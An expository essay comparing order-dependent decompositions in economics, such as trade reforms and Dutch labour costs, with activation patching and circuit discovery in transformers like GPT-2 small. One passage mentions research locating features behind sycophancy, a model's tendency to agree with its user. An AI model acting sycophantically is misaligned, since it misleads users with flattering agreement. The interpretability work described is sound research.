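# Non-unique path decompositions and the reliability of circuit claims

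## Dividing one effect among several parts

A decomposition divides a total effect into contributions from separate parts, which add up to the total. Economists use decompositions to work out, for example, how much of a rise in a country's wage bill came from higher wages and how much from growing demand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use them to work out which internal components produced a model's answer. They use these measurements to assemble circuits, which are sets of components and connections that they believe produce a given behaviour. A circuit can serve as evidence in a safety argument, for instance that a model reaches its decisions the way its developer describes.

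In both fields, a total has many exact decompositions when the parts interact. Each part's share then depends on the order in which the analyst changes the parts.

### A product of two factors

Suppose a shop sells 10 loaves a day at 2 each, and a year later sells 20 a day at 3 each. Its daily revenue has risen by 40, from 20 to 60. How much of that rise is due to the change in price?

One analyst changes the price first. Ten loaves at 3 bring in 30, so the price contributes 10, and the extra loaves, which now sell at 3 each, contribute the other 30. A colleague changes the number of loaves first. Twenty loaves at 2 bring in 40, so the loaves contribute 20 and the price contributes 20. Both divisions add up to 40 with nothing left over. De Boer (2006), in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, writes out the two orders for any product of two factors. With "old" for the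 baseline (the state from which one measures the change, here the earlier year) and "new" for the final state, they are:

- change in *xy* = (change in *x*) × old *y* + new *x* × (change in *y*)
- change in *xy* = (change in *x*) × new *y* + old *x* × (change in *y*)

The analysts disagree about 10 units of revenue, which come from selling ten extra loaves at 1 more apiece. This revenue is the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, and it appears only if both changes happen. Revenue is 20 with neither change, 30 with the new price alone, 40 with the new quantity alone and 60 with both, so the interaction is 60 − 30 − 40 + 20 = 10. The price gets 30 − 20 = 10 when it goes first and 60 − 40 = 20 when it goes last. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the same sum rearranged, so with two parts the amount in dispute always equals the interaction.

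If the total is a sum with one term per part, changing a part alters only its own term, so the effect is divided the same way whatever order the parts are changed in. For example, if total revenue is bread revenue plus newspaper revenue, a rise of 10 in bread revenue adds 10 to the total whatever happens to newspaper revenue.

The share of the effect in dispute also depends on the size of the changes. In the bread example, the interaction is the product of the two changes, 1 × 10, and makes up a quarter of the total. If the price had risen only from 2 to 2.1 and the quantity from 10 to 11, revenue would have risen by 3.1, with 1 clearly due to the price, 2 to the quantity and 0.1 in dispute.

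An analyst can change *n* parts in *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for three parts and 24 for four. Say the owner also opens a second, identical shop, so that revenue goes from 20 to 120. The price now contributes 10 if it changes first, 20 if it changes second and 40 if it changes last. De Boer lists the six orderings for three factors and finds no reason to prefer any of them. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with bank forecasts, likewise starts from the fact that every ordering divides the gap between two forecasts exactly, but the amount assigned to each input can change materially with the order. Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), in *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, computed all 24 forms of a four-factor decomposition for the Netherlands and found a large spread between them. An analyst can average over the orderings,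 but this is another rule for dividing up the interaction and does not remove it.

### Transformers, patching and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between tokens. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to each position up to that point and copies over a mixture of the information at those positions, in proportion to the weights. MLPs transform the information at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

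The layers communicate through the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a running sum: every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, put this in one line:

final stream = input + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output)

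The stream is a sum of terms, but that does not make their effects additive. Unlike bread and newspapers in the shop example, the terms are not independent. A late head computes its output from what earlier components have written, so changing an early term also changes later ones. An attention head's output is also a product of two factors, a weight and the content it copies, just like price times quantity. Changing the prompt usually changes both.

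In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) applied the calculation from the bread example to transformers, with one component as the first part and everything that bypasses it as the second. They proved that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves, how far the rest moves, and how strongly the later computation curves. If the later computation just adds the two effects, the interaction is zero. For two nearly identical prompts, the interaction tends to be small, as it was with the small price rise.

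Activation patching is the usual way to change one part of a network at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves every component's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component gives each one a score. Because the prompts share their language and grammar, patching components that deal only with those does not shift the answer. The experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, which may give different scores.

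High-scoring components are candidates for a circuit, which is a part of the network's graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with uninformative values and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Barez and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a circuit is necessary (removing it damages the behaviour) and whether it is sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour alone).

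### The standard test case

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that most later work returns to. It studies GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a task called indirect object identification. Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced a version of this procedure through 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the score.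 GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but the circuit is still a reference for new methods, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", register that the name has occurred before, and where |
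| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject ("S"), John |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers raise |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are out of action |

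### Four sources of disagreement

Two competent analysts can reach very different circuits on this one task. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran automated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published software. Of these, 7,561 returned a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits had 4% of their edges in common. Mahale then used a fixed rule to convert each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator, and the statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

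Some of that spread reflects circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the location still differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the method does better than chance. These results come from one small model and one task. Still, the 73% figure combines quite different kinds of disagreement.

An effect is a change from some baseline, so two analysts who use different baselines are answering different questions and may both be right. If the shop had already charged 3 in the earlier year, the price would have contributed nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about contrasting prompts for the name task. Replacing all the names with three different ones removes the repetition, so heads that detect repetition show up. Making "Mary" the repeated name instead of "John" keeps a repetition, so the patching traces which name is the indirect object and where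 it stands. In Mahale's grid, the combination of how the software blanks out a component and which contrasting prompts it uses accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes the data and the contrasting inputs in the claim itself.

**The order or path of changes.** Analysts who use the same comparison and the same list of parts can still divide the effect differently if they change the parts in a different order. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers and were surprised that the score dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured one of these backups, head 2 in layer 10. Patching it lowered the score by 0.05 while the name movers were working and by 0.31 after they were knocked out. As in the bread example, the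 difference of 0.26 is an interaction, and it is credited to whichever part the analyst changes last. A circuit of 26 heads can be changed in about 4 × 10²⁶ orders, and patching each head once, alone, measures only the first step of each. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) argues that patching a single site cannot in general settle whether two heads interact. Analysts also choose whether to let later components respond to a patch or hold them fixed, which can change the division too.

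How an effect is divided depends on the units chosen. Suppose the owner of the two shops reports only total loaves, which went from 10 to 40, instead of counting shops and loaves per shop separately. The price can now contribute 10 or 40 but no longer 20, though the business is the same. Researchers face the same choice when they describe a circuit in whole heads, single neurons or features, which are patterns of activity that stand for a concept. Barez and colleagues note that circuits at these different levels are hard to compare. The count of 26 heads also depends on a choice of units, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout. With every MLP after the first layer knocked out, the model could not do the task at all.

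Counting conventions matter just as much. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that, for the same predictions and attribution scores, the number of components needed to reach 90% differed by two to three orders of magnitude between conventions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits were up to 85 percentage points more accurate when tested with all outgoing edges of their components than with only the edges the search had selected.

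The division also depends on the scale of measurement. The price rose by a factor of 1.5 and the quantity by a factor of 2, so revenue rose by a factor of 3, with no interaction left to divide. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so an interaction that appears when the change is measured in money can disappear when it is measured as a ratio. In Mahale's study, the measure of the model's output influenced the filed statements more than any other setting, but fixing it only reduced the disagreement from 73% to 59%.

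Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side, and its output is correct if either one works. Each circuit passes a faithfulness test on its own, so an analyst who finds only one has correctly identified a sufficient circuit but missed half of what the model does. Assigning credit in order gives all of it to whichever circuit comes first. Averaging over the orders gives each circuit half, which hides the fact that either is sufficient.

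Something like this happens in trained models. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open research models, for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but edges found with one group of tokens also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. Mahale looked for the same kind of equivalence among the GPT-2 circuits and did not find it; their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. Two circuits with few edges in common may therefore reflect one mechanism or two, and comparing their edges is not enough to tell which.

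## How far economists' answers moved with the order

In the bread example, changing the order moved 10 of the 40 units of revenue from one factor to the other. Economists have run the same check on models of whole economies, where many more parts interact. In a model of world trade, the order determined whether one reform helped or harmed North America. In a model of the Dutch economy, it determined which of two causes did more to raise labour costs in bars and restaurants.

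### Three trade reforms in six orders

Harrison, Horridge and Pearson, in *Decomposing Simulation Results with Respect to Exogenous Shocks*, reworked a study of free trade around the Pacific that Linda Young and Karen Huff had carried out with the GTAP model. This is a general equilibrium model, a large system of equations for production, consumption and trade in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. To find the effect of a reform, an economist removes the tariffs from the equations, solves them again and compares the two solutions. Here the model divided the world into ten regions: nine in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), plus the rest of the world. The reform had three packages:

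- internal: the APEC regions remove their import barriers against one another
- inward: the APEC regions remove their barriers against imports from the rest of the world
- outward: the rest of the world removes its barriers against imports from APEC

Together the packages cost North America 2,252 million dollars of welfare. Harrison and colleagues worked out how much each package adds at its turn in each of the six possible orders (in millions of dollars):

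| Order | Internal | Inward | Outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal, inward, outward | −6,611 | −10,108 | 14,467 |
| internal, outward, inward | −6,611 | −13,577 | 17,936 |
| inward, internal, outward | −2,725 | −13,994 | 14,467 |
| inward, outward, internal | 2,762 | −13,994 | 8,980 |
| outward, internal, inward | −1,809 | −13,577 | 13,134 |
| outward, inward, internal | 2,762 | −18,148 | 13,134 |
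| average | −2,039 | −13,900 | 13,686 |

Every row adds up to −2,252 million, but the internal package costs North America 6,611 million if it comes first and brings in 2,762 million if it comes last. That difference is more than four times the total being explained. The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, since the total is small only because large gains and losses nearly cancel. But the gap between the lowest and highest answers is still large relative to each package's average, at 58% for the inward package and 65% for the outward one.

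The answers differ because each package acts on an economy already changed by the earlier ones. In a standard example from trade economics, the APEC regions drop tariffs only against each other. A North American importer may then switch from a cheap supplier outside APEC to a more expensive one inside it, because only the outside supplier's goods still face the tariff. The country loses the tariff revenue and pays more for the goods. If the tariff on outsiders has already gone, the importer has no reason to switch, and the internal package does less harm. The internal package's effect was −6,611 before the inward package and −2,725 after it, which fits this account, though other mechanisms could also produce these figures.

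Some numbers appear twice in the table because a package's contribution depends only on which packages are already in place, not on the order in which they were added. With three packages, there are four possibilities for each one: neither of the others is in place, one is, the other is, or both are. With *n* parts, each part has up to 2^(*n*−1) distinct contributions, which is 8 for four parts and 128 for eight.

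Trying each package alone on the original economy avoids choosing an order, but the separate effects don't sum to the total effect. They are −6,611, −13,994 and 13,134, which come to −7,471, more than three times the actual loss. Patching each attention head alone has the same drawback.

In all six rows, the inward package costs North America at least 10,108 million, the outward package brings in at least 8,980 million, and the internal package's effect falls between the two. An analyst can therefore safely say which package helped most and which hurt most, but not whether the internal package helped or hurt.

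Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one order. Young and Huff took the packages in the order of the top row, partly because the rest of the world seemed unlikely to open its markets to APEC before APEC had opened its own. For a government that expects that order, the top row shows what each step would add. Harrison and colleagues also wanted to divide the loss among the ten regions whose barriers came down. Ten regions can lower their barriers in more than 3 million orders, none obviously more plausible than the rest, so they used the straight-line rule, which moves everything together in small steps. It assigned a loss of 34,542 million to North America's own reforms and a gain of 12,995 million to Japan's.

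Harrison and colleagues chose this atypical case partly because the model is strongly nonlinear here, which makes the methods disagree more. GEMPACK's *More about the Theory of Subtotals*, a help page for the modelling software they used, says that results depend on the route, but "usually rather weakly".

The help page also has an example in which the division changes even without nonlinearity. A government can let in more cloth and wheat by cutting two tariffs or by raising two import quotas. Even if it sets the quotas so that the economy ends up in the same state, the welfare gain divides differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting the cloth tariff adds 10 units of cloth imports but removes 2 of wheat, because buyers switch, and that cutting the wheat tariff adds 6 of wheat. If every imported unit is worth 1, the total gain is 14, of which the cloth tariff gets 8 and the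 wheat tariff 6. But cloth imports rose by 10 and wheat imports by 4, so an analyst who divides the gain between the quotas gives cloth 10 and wheat 4. The divisions differ because wheat imports respond to the cloth reform in the tariff calculation but are held fixed in the quota calculation. Researchers who patch a network must also choose whether to let its later components respond or hold them fixed.

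### Labour costs in 214 Dutch sectors

Dietzenbacher and Los published their study of the Netherlands in 1998 and again in Spanish, as *Técnicas de descomposición estructural* (2005). They wanted to explain the change in labour costs in each of 214 sectors between 1986 and 1992.

The economists' model starts from an input-output table, which records what every sector buys from every other. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives a square matrix of coefficients, *A*. Suppose bakers use 0.4 units of flour per unit of bread, and mills use 0.1 units of bread in their canteens per unit of flour. If customers buy 100 units of bread, the bakers order 40 units of flour. To produce it, the mills order 4 units of bread, for which the bakers order another 1.6 units of flour, and so on. The orders shrink quickly, and total output comes to about 104.2 units of bread and 41.7 units of flour.

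The Leontief inverse, *L*, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, adds up these rounds for all sectors at once:

*L* = *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹

*I*, the identity matrix, stands for the goods that customers buy, *A* for what the producers of those goods need, *A*² for what their suppliers need, and so on. Each power of *A* covers all supply chains of one length. Each entry of *L* is the output that one sector must produce, directly and indirectly, for each unit of another sector's product that customers buy.

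Labour costs are then a product of four factors:

labour costs = *u* × *L* × *B* × *f*

Here *u* is the labour cost per unit of a sector's output, *L* represents production technology, *B* is the mix of products that customers buy, and *f* is the level of their demand in five categories, such as household consumption and exports. The tables are in current prices, so changes in *L* reflect prices as well as technology.

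Four factors can change in 24 orders. The table gives the lowest, highest and mean contributions for two sectors, in millions of guilders. Labour costs rose by 227 million in bars and restaurants and by 7,500 million in wholesale trade.

| Factor | Bars: lowest | Bars: highest | Bars: mean | Wholesale: lowest | Wholesale: highest | Wholesale: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit | 16.1 | 32.6 | 23.9 | 1,902.6 | 2,607.2 | 2,249.5 |
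| Technology | 19.0 | 27.4 | 23.1 | 387.9 | 614.1 | 492.8 |
| Mix of demand | 83.1 | 120.3 | 101.3 | 597.3 | 911.5 | 745.0 |
| Level of demand | 59.3 | 99.3 | 78.8 | 3,606.2 | 4,428.4 | 4,012.7 |

For bars and restaurants, the order can change whether the mix or the level of demand appears to matter more. In one order, the mix explains 53% of the rise and the level 26%. In another, the mix explains 37% and the level 44%. Both orders are exact, and Dietzenbacher and Los see no theoretical reason to prefer either.

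In wholesale trade, the level of demand ranks first and the labour cost per unit second in every order, because their ranges do not overlap with each other or with those of the other factors. The same holds for the country as a whole, where the level of demand explains 60% to 69% of the rise in labour costs, depending on the order. The ranges for technology and the mix of demand overlap, so the table alone does not show which of the two matters more.

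Across all sectors, the gap between the lowest and highest answers averaged 31% of the mean for the level of demand, 43% for labour cost per unit, 55% for technology and 60% for the mix of demand. The gaps for technology and the mix of demand were about as large as those for the inward and outward trade packages, although nobody chose the Dutch sectors for being especially nonlinear.

An answer can vary little across orders and still be unreliable. In retail trade, technology contributed between 6.6 and 9.2 million guilders in all 24 orders. De Boer later repeated the calculation with log-mean weights, a rule that needs no ordering, and got either 342 million or −9 million, depending only on how the input-output table treated value added tax and trade and transport margins (the mark-ups between producer and buyer). In most sectors where the margins matter little, de Boer's results stayed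 close to the mean of the 24 orders, so the margins probably caused most of the gap in retail trade.

### Two shortcuts

Calculating 24 orders for 214 sectors is a lot of work, and many economists used only two. With 0 for the earlier year, 1 for the later year and Δ for a change, these are:

- Δ*w* = Δ*u* *L*₀ *B*₀ *f*₀ + *u*₁ Δ*L* *B*₀ *f*₀ + *u*₁ *L*₁ Δ*B* *f*₀ + *u*₁ *L*₁ *B*₁ Δ*f*
- Δ*w* = Δ*u* *L*₁ *B*₁ *f*₁ + *u*₀ Δ*L* *B*₁ *f*₁ + *u*₀ *L*₀ Δ*B* *f*₁ + *u*₀ *L*₀ *B*₀ Δ*f*

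The factors change from left to right in the upper line and from right to left in the lower line. Economists call these the polar decompositions, but any order and its reverse make a similar pair. De Boer counts 12 such pairs among the 24 orders, and which pair is "polar" depends on the order in which the analyst happened to write the factors in the formula.

The mean of the two polar forms still closely approximates the mean of all 24. For labour costs, it was between 99.6% and 100% of the full mean, averaged over the sectors. In any pair of factors, each comes first in one of the two forms, so averaging the forms splits every two-way interaction evenly, as averaging over all the orders does. Only interactions among three or more factors can make the two means differ. The approximation is also close for the trade figures. Averaging the top order in that table with its reverse gives about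 −1,920, −14,130 and 13,800, each within 230 million of the average over all six orders.

However, the polar forms are a poor guide to the range. For technology's contribution to labour costs, they covered less than half of it in 54% of the sectors. An analyst who calculates only these two forms will usually get the mean about right but may think it much more certain than it is.

The other common shortcut is to hold all the other factors halfway between their old and new values while changing one. In the example with two bread shops, revenue rose from 20 to 120 and the price rose by 1. The midpoints are 15 loaves per shop and 1.5 shops, so the price's share of the increase is 1 × 15 × 1.5 = 22.5. The shares for the loaves and the extra shop are 37.5 each, which brings the total to 97.5, slightly less than the actual increase of 100. The fit was even better in the Dutch data, with an error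 below 2% in 197 of the 211 sectors where labour costs had changed.

Dietzenbacher and Los warn that this apparently single correct answer "only conceals the problem". The price could still contribute 10, 20 or 40 depending on the order. The error is small because the midpoint shares nearly add up to the total, but the shares from every exact order add up to it too.

### Merging sectors

The differences did not cancel out in coarser models. Dietzenbacher and Los merged the 214 sectors into 113, 59, 27 and finally one. The average gap for technology was 55% of the mean with 214 sectors, 50% with 27 and still 36.5% with one. When they instead kept the 214 sectors and added up the results afterwards, the gap for technology was 30% for total Dutch labour costs.

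Merging producers in the statistics can also change the answer. Suppose a power station emits 2 tonnes per unit of output and a heating plant emits 1 tonne. Output shifts from 10 units each to 5 units of power and 15 of heat, so emissions fall from 30 to 25 tonnes. Neither plant has become cleaner, so an analyst with separate figures attributes the whole fall to the shift in output. If the statistics combine the two plants, total output stays at 20 units while emissions per unit drop from 1.5 to 1.25 tonnes, and the whole fall looks like cleaner production. Averaging over orders can't correct this, because only one factor changes in each version and every order gives the same result.

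Rørmose (2010), in *Structural Decomposition Analysis. Sense and Sensitivity*, found that the estimated effect of fuel mix on carbon dioxide emissions from Danish industries depended on how finely the industries were classified. With 26 or 52 industries, changes in fuel mix accounted for a reduction of about 15 million tonnes between 1980 and 2007. With 130 industries, the figure was about 30 million. Rørmose traced the difference mainly to electricity and district heating, which the coarser classifications combine. The exact size of the jump is doubtful, because other calculations in the same study put the 130-industry figure at 10 to 13 million tonnes. Rørmose advises analysts to use the most detailed data available, or at least to keep the heaviest polluters separate.

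Wood (2009), in *Structural decomposition analysis of Australia's greenhouse gas emissions*, worked with 344 sectors and merged them only after the analysis. Su and Ang (2012), in *Structural Decomposition Analysis Applied to Energy and Emissions*, say that merging sectors, regions or time periods affects every structural decomposition study.

The spread also depends on whether an analyst compares only the first and last years or divides up each year's change and adds the results. Rørmose tried both. Using only the end years, the fuel mix accounted for a reduction of between 0.2 and 33 million tonnes, depending on the order. The range shrank to between 5.0 and 9.6 million tonnes with yearly steps. Small steps leave little interaction between the factors to divide, and yearly data also follow the path the economy actually took.

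But using yearly steps changed some answers a lot. The structure of final demand now accounted for an average reduction of 19.4 million tonnes, outside the range of 3.4 to 15.1 million found across all orders using only the end years. The yearly version also used different prices, which may explain part of the difference.

### Which checks became customary

Averaging became the usual response. In 2006 de Boer described the mean of the two polar forms as the most commonly used solution. Wang and Yang (2023) surveyed 314 structural decomposition papers from 2016 to 2021 in *Decomposition analysis applied to energy and emissions*. They call the method of Dietzenbacher and Los the convention and report that log-mean methods are gaining ground. Trade modellers instead adopted the straight-line division, which GEMPACK now calculates automatically.

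Economists also check the formal properties of a method. One is that the shares should add up to the total. Another is time reversal: swapping the two years should change the sign of each share and nothing else. A single order fails this test. In the one-shop example, when the price changes first, price's share is 10 going forwards but −20 going backwards, from 20 loaves at 3 to 10 loaves at 2. Averaging over both orders gives 15 and −15, which passes. *Decomposition analysis* (De Boer and Rodrigues, 2019) provides a decision tree for choosing a method by properties like these.

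These checks help an analyst choose an averaging rule, but they do not measure how much the answers vary. Dietzenbacher and Los recommended reporting the range or standard deviation with every mean. Analysts can easily skip this step, because those who calculate only the polar forms, or accept the software's single answer, never see the full range.

The Danish model has eight factors and therefore 40,320 orders, but each factor has only 128 distinct contributions. Rørmose recommends taking the unweighted average of those 128. This saves work, but the shares may no longer add up exactly to the total, because some of the 128 values occur in many more orders than others. The same shortcut applied to the trade table gives a total of −2,423 instead of −2,252.

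Rørmose concludes that the results are "quite robust". But the estimated effect of one factor, the division of final demand among categories such as exports and household consumption, ranges from a reduction of 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to an increase of 7.5 million, depending on the order. The average is an increase of 1.8 million tonnes.

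## Fixing the comparison before any patching

Economists who compare two years have an old and a new value for every factor, so they can start by choosing the order in which to change the factors. A neural network doesn't come with a baseline like this, so before patching anything, a researcher has to choose a contrasting prompt, a value to replace a component's own output, a measure of the model's output and a set of prompts to average over. These choices determine the effect that the researcher later divides up, and averaging over orderings cannot correct a poor choice.

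### The contrasting prompt

A contrasting prompt should differ from the original only in what the researcher wants to trace. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to make the smallest change that removes the cue for the answer while keeping the number of tokens the same so that the positions line up. In the name task, this means filling the same sentence with three unrelated names. A researcher looking for the components that make the model predict a name at all needs a contrasting prompt that is followed by something other than a name.

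The contrasting prompts can differ too much from the prompts being studied. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a search for the features behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, on multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting prompts were ordinary web or encyclopedia text, the search could not isolate anything specific to sycophancy, because the two sets of prompts also differed in format.

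The comparison prompt can also be too similar to the original. A paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged, so the search has no change in the answer to trace. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, therefore uses answer-changing edits to find a circuit and answer-preserving edits to test whether the circuit still holds when the prompt is reworded.

The choice among reasonable contrasts may matter less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares several contrasts for a protein model that detects repeated segments, and finds that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism.

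### The replacement value

Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on the original prompt, 4 on the contrasting prompt and 5 on average over the task, and each unit of output adds 1 to the model's score. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the score by 6, using the contrasting value lowers it by 2, and using the mean lowers it by 1. Each figure measures the neuron's effect relative to a different baseline.

| Replacement value | Question | When it fits |
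|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the model lose without anything this component writes? | The claim includes constant contributions, such as a signal that a name is due |
| Mean over a set of prompts | What does it lose if the component no longer distinguishes between these prompts? | The claim takes for granted whatever the prompts have in common |
| Value from another prompt | What changes if the component responds as it did to the other prompt? | The claim is about the difference between the two prompts |
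| Optimised constant | How well could the rest of the model do without information from this component? | The claim is that the model needs, or does not need, that information |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows the difference in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, while zeroing it breaks the program. An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and penalized three search algorithms for missing it, although the algorithms worked by swapping values between inputs. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the swaps and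 had all the algorithms score connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, and later layers may never have received it in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used zeros to compare circuits across six tasks, then repeated the experiments with means. The conclusions held with both, which is more informative than either run alone.

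Replacing a component's output with its value from another prompt can push the model towards that prompt's answer. Miller and colleagues replaced every component's output in a task with three possible sports. When they used mean values, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, as often as it would by guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model never chose the right one.

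Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to separate the loss of information from this kind of interference. They replaced a component's value with the constant that keeps the model's output closest to normal, on average over the task. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, and the best constant does at most that much. For the median component on the name task, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as a random prompt's value. By this measure, most of the damage from the usual replacements is interference. However, the optimised constant may be a value that the component never takes on a real prompt.

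### How far the scores moved

Miller and colleagues listed six choices in a test of faithfulness:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output or single connections
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove the original prompt's information or restore it
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

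They then varied the test of the 26-head circuit for the name task, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs raised the median well above 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Faithfulness was lower when the replacement values came from other prompts instead of means, and when outputs were replaced at every position instead of only those outside the circuit's stated positions. Using more prompts to compute each mean raised faithfulness.

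More recent measurements confirm that the replacement value affects a circuit's score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the same circuit on a scale from 0 (a model with no circuit left in place) to 1 (the full model). The circuit scored 0.956 with means as the replacement values, 0.906 with optimised constants and 0.644 with values from other prompts.

### The output measure and the prompt set

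The difference between the logits for Mary and John is unaffected by anything that raises both equally. It suits a claim about how the model chooses between the two names, but it will miss components that make a name likely in the first place. The probability of the right name and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved, both reflect these components.

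Researchers also need to state whether they average scores across prompts before dividing the circuit's score by the full model's, or divide first. Suppose the full model scores 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit scores 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit keeps 100% of the average score. But it keeps 200% on the first prompt and 80% on the second, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the result was substantially higher. The percentages also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the reported average describes few prompts well.

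A test set on which the model is nearly always right can reveal little about how it fails. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets. With means as replacements, the 26-head circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit is therefore good evidence about how the model finds the right name, but not about why it sometimes picks the other one. Zhang and colleagues searched for the missing parts and added 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

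With values from other prompts, the original circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, even though its average faithfulness was much lower. There are only two names to choose from, so a less accurate circuit will match more of the model's errors by accident. The higher match rate therefore need not mean that the circuit explained the errors better.

### Circuits as estimates

Even with all these choices fixed, a circuit depends on which prompts are in the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small on the name task, one prompt at a time. A connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. Edge attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates each effect from the slope of the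 output score. With this method, the variation often exceeded the mean.

An average can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is about a twentieth of the mean. But a circuit search keeps or drops each connection depending on whether its score passes a cut-off, so small errors can change the result for many connections.

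Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on altered data to see how much the resulting circuits varied. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They bootstrapped the prompts by drawing 100 new samples with replacement, so each sample repeated some prompts and left out roughly a third.

| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
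|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits with 100 connections each, overlaps of 0.561 and 0.79 mean they share about 72 and 88 connections, respectively. The last row makes paraphrasing look better than it should, because Méloux and colleagues excluded the subject–verb agreement task from it, and circuits for that task were among the least accurate.

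Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. On a task of completing a year with a later one, two settings produced Llama circuits with 28 and 10 connections, of which they shared three (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. The overlap fell as low as 0.071 on the name task, but there the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence about how the model works.

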